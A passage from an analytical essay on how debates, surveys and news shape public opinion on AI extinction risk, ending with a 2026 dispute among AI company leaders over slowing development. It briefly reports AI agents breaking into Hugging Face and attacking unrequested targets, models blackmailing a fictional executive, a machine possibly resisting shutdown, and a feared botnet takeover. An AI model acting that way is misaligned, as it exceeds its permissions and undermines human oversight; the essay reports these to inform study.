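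LeCun and Mitchell won under the organiser's rule, which declares the side that gains votes the winner. They may also have argued better, but the vote is very weak evidence of that. It is better evidence that a clear majority of the people who answered the email still supported the motion.

### The Harvard event of March 2026

Kestin and Soares avoided some of these problems by comparing the same people's answers before and after a public event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on the case he and Eliezer Yudkowsky make in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

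About 180 people attended. Of these, 129 answered an anonymous survey beforehand and 113 answered afterwards, and Kestin and Soares could match 89 who did both. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies went largely unimpeded.

The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher range, six moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range, so about 39% changed their answer, a share that can't be calculated from the Munk vote.

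The change depended heavily on how much people said they already knew about the subject:

| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Same | Lowered estimate | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing about the subject before, and raised their estimate.

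Newcomers and experts started from similar estimates, so room to rise doesn't explain why the newcomers' estimates changed more. The arguments may have affected the newcomers more because they hadn't heard them before. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to weigh the counterarguments, such as the one about language models. That is possible, but only two of the ten experts changed their estimates, and the researchers call the evidence weak.

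Another problem is that they asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone whose view had just changed a lot might decide that she hadn't known much before, which would create part of the pattern in the table. Asking people as they arrived would have prevented this.

#### Why the median jumped by 20 points

Kestin and Soares also report that the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. This looks like a much larger change than the average rise of 6.4 points mostly because of the answer ranges.

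Respondents chose ranges such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and the researchers recorded the midpoint of each. The median of the 89 answers, which is the 45th when they are put in order, was in the 40–60% range before the event and the 60–80% range afterwards. It was therefore recorded as 50% and then 70%, and no value in between was possible.

In principle, one person could cause the whole jump. If 44 people were at 60% or above before an event and 45 were afterwards, the recorded median would rise by 20 points, even if the extra person had moved only from 59% to 61%. The average is less sensitive to one person's move, but it also depends on the assumption that people were in the middle of their ranges, so a person who moved from 41% to 59% would count as unchanged.

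A careful writer would report that about a third of the people who answered twice gave a higher answer the second time, and that the average rose by roughly six points. Reporting that the median rose from 50% to 70% would be accurate, but it would mislead almost anyone who didn't know about the ranges.

#### What the study can't show

A split as uneven as 29 to 6 would have been very rare if upward and downward moves had been equally likely, so something other than luck probably changed the answers. But the study had no control group of comparable people who didn't attend, so the cause could be the arguments, the setting or the survey itself. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who had just heard a speaker warn of extinction may have felt some pressure to report a higher figure. Anonymous answers reduce that pressure but don't remove it.

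The audience had also chosen to attend an event about a book with "everyone dies" in the title. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the matched group agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority, and afterward 96% did. In a YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters in July 2023, 70% agreed with the same statement, and in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates only about 40% did. AI improved a lot between those surveys, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the people in the hall were clearly not typical.

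The matched results leave out half of the audience. Matching stops them from distorting the comparison, but it doesn't show how they reacted. If none of the 40 people who answered only the first survey changed their view, the average rise among all 129 first-survey respondents would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. If some of the 40 left because the talk annoyed them, the average rise could be even lower.

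Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the book and the study, and his co-author chaired the conversation. Both had an interest in finding that the event had worked. To their credit, they published the experts' downward moves and a long list of limitations, but the list doesn't include their own roles. The easiest remedy would have been to let someone with no part in the event write the questions and analyse the answers.

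Kestin and Soares also read too much into the rise in people's confidence. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and it rose most among people who had known only a little. They take this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs and gained clarity, but the survey didn't test whether people understood the subject better. A speaker with poor arguments and a good manner can also make an audience more confident.

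### What an "undecided" option shows

The Munk vote offered two choices. In early 2026 a debate run by the University of British Columbia's Okanagan campus added a third, "uncertain", when it asked a full theatre in Kelowna whether AI would enhance or diminish the human experience. About 40% chose enhance, 18% chose diminish and nearly half said they were uncertain, according to Castanet's *Debaters, audience test AI's influence on the human experience*.

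Neither side has a majority, and "uncertain" is the most popular answer. Among people who chose a side, AI's supporters lead by about 69% to 31%, a wider margin than in either Toronto vote. Either side might have won a vote that forced everyone to choose, depending on how the uncertain half guessed.

The audience's most common one-word description of AI was also negative: "scary". Yet more than twice as many people expected AI to enhance human life as expected it to diminish it. People can find a technology frightening and still expect it to do more good than harm, so a question about feelings is no substitute for one about risk. Castanet reported no second vote, so we can't tell how the debate affected the uncertain half.

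"Undecided" can mean several things. At an earlier American debate on the motion "Don't Trust the Promises of Artificial Intelligence", 30% of voters were for, 41% were against and 29% were undecided. Vice's *how to turn people cynical about artificial intelligence* took the undecided share as a sign that those people knew little about the topic, and the reporter's neighbour said exactly that. But an expert who finds the evidence balanced would also choose "undecided", and someone who thinks the motion is too vague to answer might too. A follow-up question asking people why they are undecided would separate these groups.

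People watching online could also vote in that debate. This makes a before-and-after comparison even harder, because they can join late or leave unnoticed.

### How to measure an event properly

The organiser should first write a question that means the same thing to everyone, such as "What is the chance that AI causes the death of every human being before 2100, allowing for whatever people do to prevent it?" A permanent loss of human control should be a separate question. People should be able to answer in percentages or in odds, or to say that they don't know. If the audience is large, the organiser can randomly give half of them a percentage box and half an odds box to see how much the format affects the answers. Each person should keep the same format throughout.

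The organiser then needs to match each person's answers across the two surveys without learning who they are. A random number on each ticket is enough, if people enter it in both surveys. Questions about what people already know and believe belong in the first survey.

With matched answers, the organiser can publish every kind of movement as well as the final score. The numbers in this example are invented, for an audience of 200 voting on a motion:

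| Before | For after | Against after | Undecided after | No second answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | 58 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 80 |
| Against | 5 | 37 | 3 | 5 | 50 |
| Undecided | 20 | 22 | 18 | 10 | 70 |

Of the 177 people who voted twice, 64 changed their answer. Support for the motion rose from 72 to 83, and opposition rose from 45 to 67. The opponents "win" because they gained 22 votes and the supporters gained 11. But both sides gained mainly from undecided voters, and only 13 people switched sides. Most debates publish only a single swing figure, which would leave out nearly all of this detail.

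A control group is harder to arrange, but if more people want tickets than there are seats, the organiser can assign the seats by lottery and ask the people who miss out to answer the same surveys on the same days. Those people can watch a recording after the last survey. If the audience's average estimate rises by seven points, and the control group's rises by three because of a frightening story about AI in the news that week, the event accounts for about four points.

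Organisers can't reliably detect small effects in small audiences. If individual changes have a standard deviation of about 15 points, a plausible guess for an audience like Harvard's, an organiser would need roughly 100 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a six-point difference. Detecting a three-point difference would take nearly 400 in each. Organisers of smaller events could pool their results if they all use the same questions.

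A follow-up survey about a month later would show whether the change lasted. Fewer people will answer it, and those who do may be the ones who care most, so the organiser should compare the same people's answers across all three surveys and report how many dropped out. A small payment for the last survey might reduce dropout. Somebody other than the speakers should run the surveys and publish the questions and the planned analysis before the event.

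Finally, the surveys should test understanding as well as agreement. After a debate like the one in Toronto, respondents could write a sentence or two explaining why Bengio thinks a machine might resist being switched off, and why LeCun thinks engineers can prevent it. Markers who don't know how each person voted could score the answers, using a guide that both speakers approved. Respondents should also answer the same questions before the debate, since some will already know the answers.

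These scores make the opinion figures easier to interpret. If listeners change their estimates and can explain both sides better than before, the arguments probably contributed to the change. If they become more confident but can explain only the side they now favour, the event has persuaded them without informing them very well. Listeners whose estimates don't change may still have learned a great deal about why other people disagree with them.

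## How public argument shapes opinion on catastrophic risk

Few people attend debates about AI risk, and most hear the arguments through a headline, a short video or a shared post. Researchers have tested the effects of such brief exposure by showing headlines, articles and arguments to people recruited online. Most of the effects are small, and they depend on what the researchers ask.

### Three effects of an argument

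Public argument can make people think about a risk, change how likely they think it is, or change what they want done about it. Each of these can happen without the others. For example, someone who reads Evan Hubinger's estimate might think about extinction for the first time and decide the idea is silly. Someone who has feared AI for years might start to support an audit law after hearing it described well, without becoming more afraid.

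| Effect | What to ask | What won't show it |
|---|---|---|
| The subject comes to mind | An open question that doesn't mention AI | A question about AI, which raises the subject by itself |
| A harm seems more or less likely | The same probability or rating question, put to people who saw the message and to comparable people who didn't | The number of people who saw the message |
| People want something different done | Support for a specific rule, or a choice between AI and other problems | A question about fear |

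To show that the argument caused the change, researchers also need to choose at random who sees it, because people who choose to read about extinction probably differ from people who don't. The view count of Jacob Coxon's resignation post doesn't even show how many different people read it or whether any of them believed it.

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) surveyed a representative sample of 1,100 people in Germany about 71 things AI might do in the next decade, from raising living standards to seeing humans as a threat. Each person rated 15 of them for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and overall value. Perceived risk and benefit together accounted for 96% of the differences in how people valued the scenarios, with benefit mattering somewhat more. Their likelihood ratings were not significantly related to how they valued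 the scenarios, which is why researchers should ask about likelihood separately.

The 96% is so high partly because it comes from comparing averages, which hide most of the disagreement between individuals. The survey also took place only once, so it can't show what persuasion would do. But it suggests that a speaker could convince an audience that superintelligence is coming soon without changing how they feel about it.

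### Do extinction headlines distract from present harms?

Lazar and colleagues, and Melanie Mitchell in Toronto, argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British.

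The experiment randomly assigned participants to read five headlines about existential risk, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, five about AI's benefits, or none at all. Each headline came with a short opening text. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of The New York Times, so that the groups' texts would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

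The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average rating. A dash means that the article gives no figure.

| Rating | February, 3,000 people | May, 3,000 people | June, 4,800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI could cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Present harms are likely (1 to 10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
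| Present harms would matter if they happened (1 to 10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, a few results will look significant by chance, so they also applied a stricter standard, which the results marked with an asterisk did not meet.

The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The average rating rose by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, as it would if one person in four moved up one point and everyone else did not change.

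Only one result supports the distraction claim. In May, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, though this result narrowly missed the stricter standard. A larger sample in June did not show the same drop. In February, the extinction headlines made people slightly more likely to think AI could cause present harms, perhaps because people who worry about one risk of a technology start to worry about others.

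Regardless of what they had read, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the two kinds of harm as about equally serious if they happened, which is surprising because existential harms include human extinction. Some people may have found extinction too remote to imagine, and others may have given a high score to anything bad.

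These experiments are good evidence against the idea that hearing about extinction makes readers stop caring about bias or lost jobs. They are weaker evidence against the main worry of Lazar and colleagues and of Andrew Ng, which was about regulators' time and priorities. A legislature can't pass every bill, even if survey respondents rate every harm as serious. A researcher could test whether priorities shifted by counting the hours that legislative committees spent on bias, surveillance and extinction before and after the May 2023 statement.

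### Human-like language and a text about danger

Mitchell also complained that people project desires onto anything that talks. Many critics blame the language that developers and journalists use, such as saying that a model "thinks" or "decides". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether that language matters in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*

Between January and May 2026, the researchers paid Americans to read seven or eight pages of published articles and answer questions before and after. Some people read about language models and others about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products. Each set of articles had two versions. In one, people read that nobody fully understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other that nobody understood "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers dropped anyone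 who failed a reading test, which left 815 people.

When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, they found evidence that human-like wording had little or no effect on 12 of their 13 measures. The result for the other was inconclusive. Participants read the wording in only one session, so the study doesn't rule out a slow effect from years of such language.

Another 97 people read a fifth packet, about the dangers of AI. It contained the Center for AI Safety's overview of catastrophic risks, a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's report on models that blackmailed a fictional executive. The researchers compared these readers' answers only with their own earlier ones, but the other four groups also show how answers changed after neutral reading. All three questions in the table used a five-point scale.

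| Measure | Danger text, before | Danger text, after | Change | Change in the four neutral groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | 2.25 | 1.85 | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Safety testing works | 2.17 | 1.85 | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| People may lose control of AI | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |

People who read about AI's dangers came to view its effect on society more negatively and had less faith in safety testing. The evidence for both changes was strong. People who read neutral text shifted slightly in the opposite direction, so taking the survey twice doesn't explain the drop.

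After reading about uncontrollable AI, people agreed slightly less than before that humans could lose control of it. Hou and colleagues called this result inconclusive. Agreement probably fell because the researchers asked different questions the second time. Participants first judged mild statements, such as that humans may rely too much on AI for important decisions, and after reading they judged stronger ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced systems off. Agreement fell in every group, but least among people who had read about danger.

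The fairest comparison is with people who read neutral articles about language models, whose agreement fell by 0.29 or 0.41 points depending on the wording. Compared with them, the danger text may have raised fear of losing control by 0.15 to 0.27 points. But the researchers didn't report this comparison, and the difference is too small to rely on. They should repeat the experiment using the same statements before and after people read the texts.

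The danger text did not change readers' other views. It did not lead them to expect AI to replace more workers or to hold developers more responsible for harm. The last result suggests that frightening the public will not automatically turn it against AI companies.

### News items

The Existential Risk Observatory, which wants more people to know about extinction risk from AI, tested seven news items in April 2023. Fifty Americans saw each item. Before and after seeing it, they rated their concern from 0 to 10 and estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction.

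| Item | Rise in average concern | Rise in average estimate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on stopping AI from going rogue | 1.5 | about 8 |
| CNN, with Stuart Russell | 1.5 | 9 |
| CNBC, with Gary Marcus | 1.3 | 9 |
| Time, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 1.3 | 11 |
| Time, by Barten and Yampolskiy | 1.3 | about 4 |
| Fox News article, on Hinton | 0.9 | about 4 |
| Fox News video, on the White House's response | 0.7 | about 8 |

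The Observatory concluded that reputable outlets persuade people more. More than 80% of viewers had some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC or Time, compared with about 58% for Fox News. But the items also differed in content. The Fox News video was about the White House's response to concerns about AI, which might have worried people less than Russell's argument for a pause whichever channel showed it. The ranking also depends on the measure, since the Fox News video raised concern the least but raised estimates as much as The Economist did. With only 50 people per item, chance could explain many of these differences.

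The rises are more believable than the ranking, because all seven items moved both averages upward, but they are probably larger than any lasting change in opinion. The Observatory describes no control group, and it questioned respondents right after they saw the item, so they may have felt the same pressure as the Harvard audience to report more concern.

### Who delivers the warning, and who answers it

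A fair test of whether a warning's source affects its credibility would show everyone the same warning and change only the named source. Zhang (2026) ran an experiment of roughly this kind, reported in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults read about AI risks from one of six sources: scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media, popular science commentators or an AI system. Half of the versions covered visible risks and half covered invisible ones. Each of the 12 groups had about 53 people, enough to detect a large difference in credibility but not a subtle one. The responses are public, so a critic of the developers could check whether people believe AI companies' warnings less than scientists' warnings.

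In an online experiment on AI's environmental effects, it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. That result may not apply to a chief executive, who, unlike them, profits from the product. David Sacks's charge against Anthropic can persuade listeners only if they care about that financial interest.

Citing experts may help less than campaigners expect. AI Impacts, the group that surveyed AI researchers, also asked about 570 Americans for their p(doom), showed each of them one of eleven short texts, including a control, and asked again. In the main round of 500 people, roughly 45 saw each text. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that the argument from expert opinion did worst, which AI Impacts found interesting because people constantly use it in public. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand did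 best, ahead of arguments about dangerous new agents.

The same survey is a small test of how open disagreement affects opinion. In the first round, far more people lowered their estimates than raised them, but this imbalance had shrunk by the fourth round. The organisers suspected that counterarguments had caused some of the early drop. A commenter on the AI Impacts write-up thought it embarrassing for humans that adding a counterargument could reverse the direction of the change, and suggested following each counterargument with a reply to see whether the direction would flip again.

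In vaccine experiments by Schmid and colleagues, an advocate who answered a denier undid part of the denier's effect, which suggests that audiences may respond to whoever spoke last. An organiser of a debate on AI could test this cheaply by tossing a coin to decide the order of the closing statements and comparing the results over many debates. The evidence from AI Impacts is thin. The organisers call their survey casual, and readers found the control text about as compelling as the real arguments, which all averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5.

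### From worry to policy

People who become more worried about AI don't necessarily want a particular law. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a summary of an Oxford master's dissertation, describes a test of different emotional appeals on 1,200 Americans. Fear and a credible message raised people's perception of risk the most. Support for regulation seemed to depend even more on whether people thought it would work.

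This makes sense, because a frightened person who thinks nothing can stop AI has little reason to support a rule. The cause could also run the other way, since people who already like regulation may be readier to believe that it works. Still, a speaker who wants a law can easily follow the practical advice. Nate Soares, for instance, could spend part of a talk explaining how governments would find out about a secret training run.

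People's response to a warning also depends on its subject. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme for getting them to act, while jobs and children were the most effective. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that existential risk did poorly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect extinction to anything in their own lives.

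Two of the paper's four authors work at the Seismic Foundation and one at the agency Blue State. They want more public engagement with AI policy, which gives them an interest in finding a message that works, though not in any particular one. Their result also fits what Hoes and Gilardi found about which harms people already consider likely.

I would advise campaigners against talking about jobs to win support for a ban on superintelligence. People who join a campaign to protect their jobs may want retraining or a tax on automation rather than a ban, and they would have no reason to stay if a developer promised them one of these. They may also feel cheated when they learn that the campaign's real aim was to ban superintelligence.

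Messages can change which policies people support when the subject is less remote. In the experiment on AI's environmental effects, negative messages increased support for regulation and reduced support for subsidies, while positive messages did the reverse.

### More people now think of AI as a cause of extinction

Experiments measure how an argument affects people who have just read it. To find out whether public opinion has changed, researchers have to ask the same question in the same words for years, as the Observatory has done since December 2022. It asks roughly 300 Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, without mentioning AI, and counts everyone who names AI, robots or computers.

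| Date | Share who named AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| Summer 2026 | 34% |

Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes awareness as rising at an increasing rate. The last rise, of ten points in well under a year, is unlikely to be chance alone. With samples of 300, the true increase was probably between 3 and 17 points. The earlier rise from 12% to 15% could easily be chance.

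The title claims too much, because the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. A commenter on *Paper Summary*, a post about the first of these studies, by Alexia Georgiadis, warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated. The commenter added that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The Observatory's own author doesn't think the 34% means much by itself.

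The trend is more reliable than any single figure. If the same kind of people take the survey each time, their politics can't explain why the share grew. The trend could still be misleading if Prolific's users changed, or if many of them had recently taken other surveys about AI.

The question measures only whether AI comes to mind. Someone who lists nuclear war, a pandemic and AI may think all three are extremely unlikely. Because the question is about extinction, it also can't show how often people think about AI when nobody has mentioned extinction.

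Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (March 2026) reported an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters in which 26% viewed AI positively, a smaller share than for ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Axios partly blamed chief executives for frightening their own customers. But the poll is hard to compare with others, and a single poll can't show a trend. Voters can also dislike AI for unrelated reasons, such as their electricity bills, without having heard of p(doom).

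### Incidents and arguments in the summer of 2026

The share of people who named AI rose between December 2025 and the summer of 2026, a period that included the break-in at Hugging Face. The Observatory suggests that faster progress, the incidents and media attention may all have contributed. Its readings are too far apart to show how the break-in, or Coxon and Hubinger in September, affected opinion.

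A pollster who had interviewed people every week would also have had trouble separating the effects of the warnings, the break-in and existing dislike of AI, since any of them could have moved the same poll in the same month. News reports about the break-in quoted people who had warned about AI for years, and the people who issued warnings in September could cite the break-in. Axios noted that Americans had also begun to dislike AI over jobs, power bills and data centres before they heard much about extinction.

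Better timing would not fully solve this, because an incident can make an argument more convincing. Suppose the break-in alone would have raised concern by three points and the warnings alone by two, but together they raised it by nine. The extra four points come from the combination, and there is no fair way to divide them between the break-in and the warnings from poll results.

An experiment could better separate the effect of the break-in from that of Hubinger's warning. Researchers could give one group an account of the break-in, a second group the warning, a third group both and a fourth neither. They would need people who hadn't heard about either, so they might have to look in a country where the events got little coverage. Even then, people's reactions to a page of text wouldn't show how they react to weeks of news.

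The September warnings may also have affected policy without changing public opinion much. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for senators on AI's dangers soon after Hubinger's post. Changing the minds of a few dozen legislators can matter more for policy than moving a poll by several points, and none of these surveys would detect it.

### Agreeing that a risk matters

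In a YouGov poll, a large majority of American voters agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. They could agree without having to give anything up, though campaigners often quote such figures as a mandate.

A voter might agree with the statement, rank AI second among the likely causes of extinction and rate the danger eight out of ten, and still vote for a candidate who promises cheaper petrol but opposes every limit on AI. His answers and his vote are consistent, because he thinks extinction matters but gives prices more weight when he votes. Three of the usual survey questions would have recorded his concern about extinction but not the greater weight he gives prices.

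To find out how people rank AI, a pollster has to make them choose between it and other issues. She could ask an open question about the most important problem facing the country, or give people ten points to divide among AI, prices, health care and crime. Better still, she could describe two invented candidates with randomly chosen positions on several policies, and calculate how many votes a promise to slow AI gains or loses. In each case she should distinguish the risk of extinction from the effect on jobs, because a voter who ranks "AI" first may be thinking about his job.

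Politicians make a similar mistake when they dismiss the risk because few voters rank it first. People seldom rank bridge safety first, but they still expect the government to inspect bridges. A low ranking shows that a subject won't decide many votes, but it is weak evidence of whether people would object to a particular rule.

### Hours instead of minutes

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls give people several hours to hear both sides, question them and talk it over, which none of these experiments did. The organisers usually invite a cross-section of the public, provide balanced briefing material and opposing experts, and survey participants before and after.

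More time would not necessarily change opinions more. People at Harvard changed their views more in an hour than the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study did in eight weeks of discussion. But many of the people at Harvard had never studied the subject closely, while the sceptics were mostly practised forecasters with firm views. Ordinary citizens given a weekend might respond like either group.

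A deliberative exercise on catastrophic risk needs a control group as much as a single debate does. The two sides should approve the briefing material together, as Kapoor and his rivals approved their joint statement. Half of the small groups should hear the case for concern first and half should hear it last, since the AI Impacts survey suggests that order may matter. Organisers should also ask participants to rank AI against other problems, and to say which rules they would accept even if those rules delayed new medicines or raised prices.

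The result would show what people think after they have had time to consider the arguments. It would predict the next opinion poll poorly, because nearly everyone else would still get the arguments from headlines.

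## Judging a developer's answers: the dispute of September to November 2026

Between September and early December 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta argued in public about how fast to build AI and whether people should ever hand decisions over to it. They argued mainly in essays, interviews and posts on X, so readers had to work out who had answered whom.

### Five tests of a public answer

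Five questions help to separate a real answer from a good performance.

1. Does the speaker state the critic's claim in words the critic would accept? Quoting the critic, with enough context, is the safest way to pass.
2. Does the speaker answer that claim? Sam Altman didn't when Fox News asked him about an AI takeover and he talked about the internet.
3. Does the speaker commit to something outsiders can check? A date, a number or a named inspector will do.
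4. Does the speaker disclose an interest? An executive with shares to sell may be right, but listeners need to know about the shares.
5. Can the critic reply before the same audience? A reply under a post on X counts for something, though few of the post's readers will see it.

An answer can pass all five tests and still be wrong about AI. The tests are also too demanding for a one-line post and work best on long, prepared answers.

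### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". In January he had said that slowing the technology substantially was untenable. He now gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had advanced much faster since the summer because it increasingly helped to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

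His plan had three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals.

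Amodei was less fair to the people who had asked for a pause in 2023. He wrote that a pause made little sense then because the question was always what to do with the extra time, and the models of the day were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. But the 2023 letter had proposed using the time to write shared safety rules that outsiders would audit. His objection doesn't apply to that proposal, which looks a lot like the first two steps of his own plan.

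Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would take in evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but later doubted that the essay's main request would be met. He said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

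Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, objected to who was proposing the slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can make the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. This is a strong point, because a slowdown that applies to everyone can protect whoever is ahead. Karpf also asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, but that question applies to only part of the plan. Amodei wanted governments involved, and wanted companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime because laws take time, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

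President Trump responded with an accord on "super intelligence", which technology leaders had signed with him at the White House by early October. Amodei later said the accord had advocated steps similar to his evaluators.

Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* gave readers a garbled version of the essay. It described the break-in at Hugging Face as an agent misbehaving in a "joint project" between that company and OpenAI, whereas Amodei had described an attack. A reader who saw only the summary would have struggled to understand why he was so alarmed.

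Later in September, Altman told the United Nations Security Council that developers should not train an AI system unless they could make a strong case that it would remain under human control. This could become a very good commitment if OpenAI published its case before each large training run, so that critics had time to examine it and object.

### Letting the evaluators in

An evaluator's access is of limited use to the public if the company can stop the evaluator from publishing. In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, responded that it wanted private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about whatever a company had withheld or cut.

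Anthropic announced its terms the next day, 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require METR to cut material in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was cut, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

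That last term is valuable because it lets METR contradict Anthropic in public. The other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators, which gives any organisation that hopes to be invited a reason to soften its criticism.

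Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thought the comparison worked against Anthropic. He said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that big banks get teams of examiners with decades of practice, whereas "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He still preferred six to none. His proposed test was whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable, which anyone can check if the company publishes how many it has.

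OpenAI was slower. On 16 November, two months after Altman's promise and on the day California sued the company, it announced that it was bringing in teams from METR and Apollo Research.

### Who wants to hand over control?

By October the argument had moved from speed to control. Altman told Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". He meant hacks, scams and misuse, not a serious loss of control to AI. He also said that some people fear AI so much that they want a single lab to control it and distribute the benefits, a trade-off he called unacceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”*).

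Altman said this while explaining how OpenAI differs from Anthropic on regulation, so listeners could take "some people" to mean Anthropic. But Amodei's September plan was for several companies to share standards, which Altman's remark did not address. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that its proposed rules would apply only to the most advanced models. That answers the complaint that the rules are too broad, but not the suggestion that Anthropic wants a monopoly.

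In early November Altman wrote on X that "people should always be in control of the future". According to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, he rejected the idea that people might end up doing whatever tasks AI systems consider worth rewarding. That idea closely resembles a passage in Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". Altman later said that losing "all agency and control and voice in the future" in exchange for curing cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch", though Amodei had never proposed that exchange.

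At The New York Times' DealBook Summit on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, an interviewer asked Altman whether Anthropic's approach was safe. He answered, "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing." The first half alone sounds like an attack on a rival, but the full answer is an argument for shared standards and more openness between companies, both of which he went on to call for, as TheWrap reported.

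Altman also said that he and Greg Brockman strongly disagreed with a gradual handover to AI. Musk has long predicted that superintelligence will leave people "like pet Labradors". In Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Altman appears to say that he doesn't want to be a Labrador but wants his children to be Labradors. The reporter probably dropped a "don't", because everything else Altman said that day suggests he doesn't want this for his children either.

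Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, joined the dispute on 22 November. Two days earlier, the mathematician Levent Alpoge had said he and Anthropic's Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem from 1859 about prime numbers. Wang took this as a sign that AI no longer lacked intelligence. He thought the remaining gaps were in specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan would reply that such gaps take a long time to close.

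According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, Wang wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." He criticised "lazy" thinking in the industry that superintelligence is inevitable and developers only have to make it safe. He wanted the whole industry to leave its "default path", but The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* noted that he didn't say whether Meta was on it.

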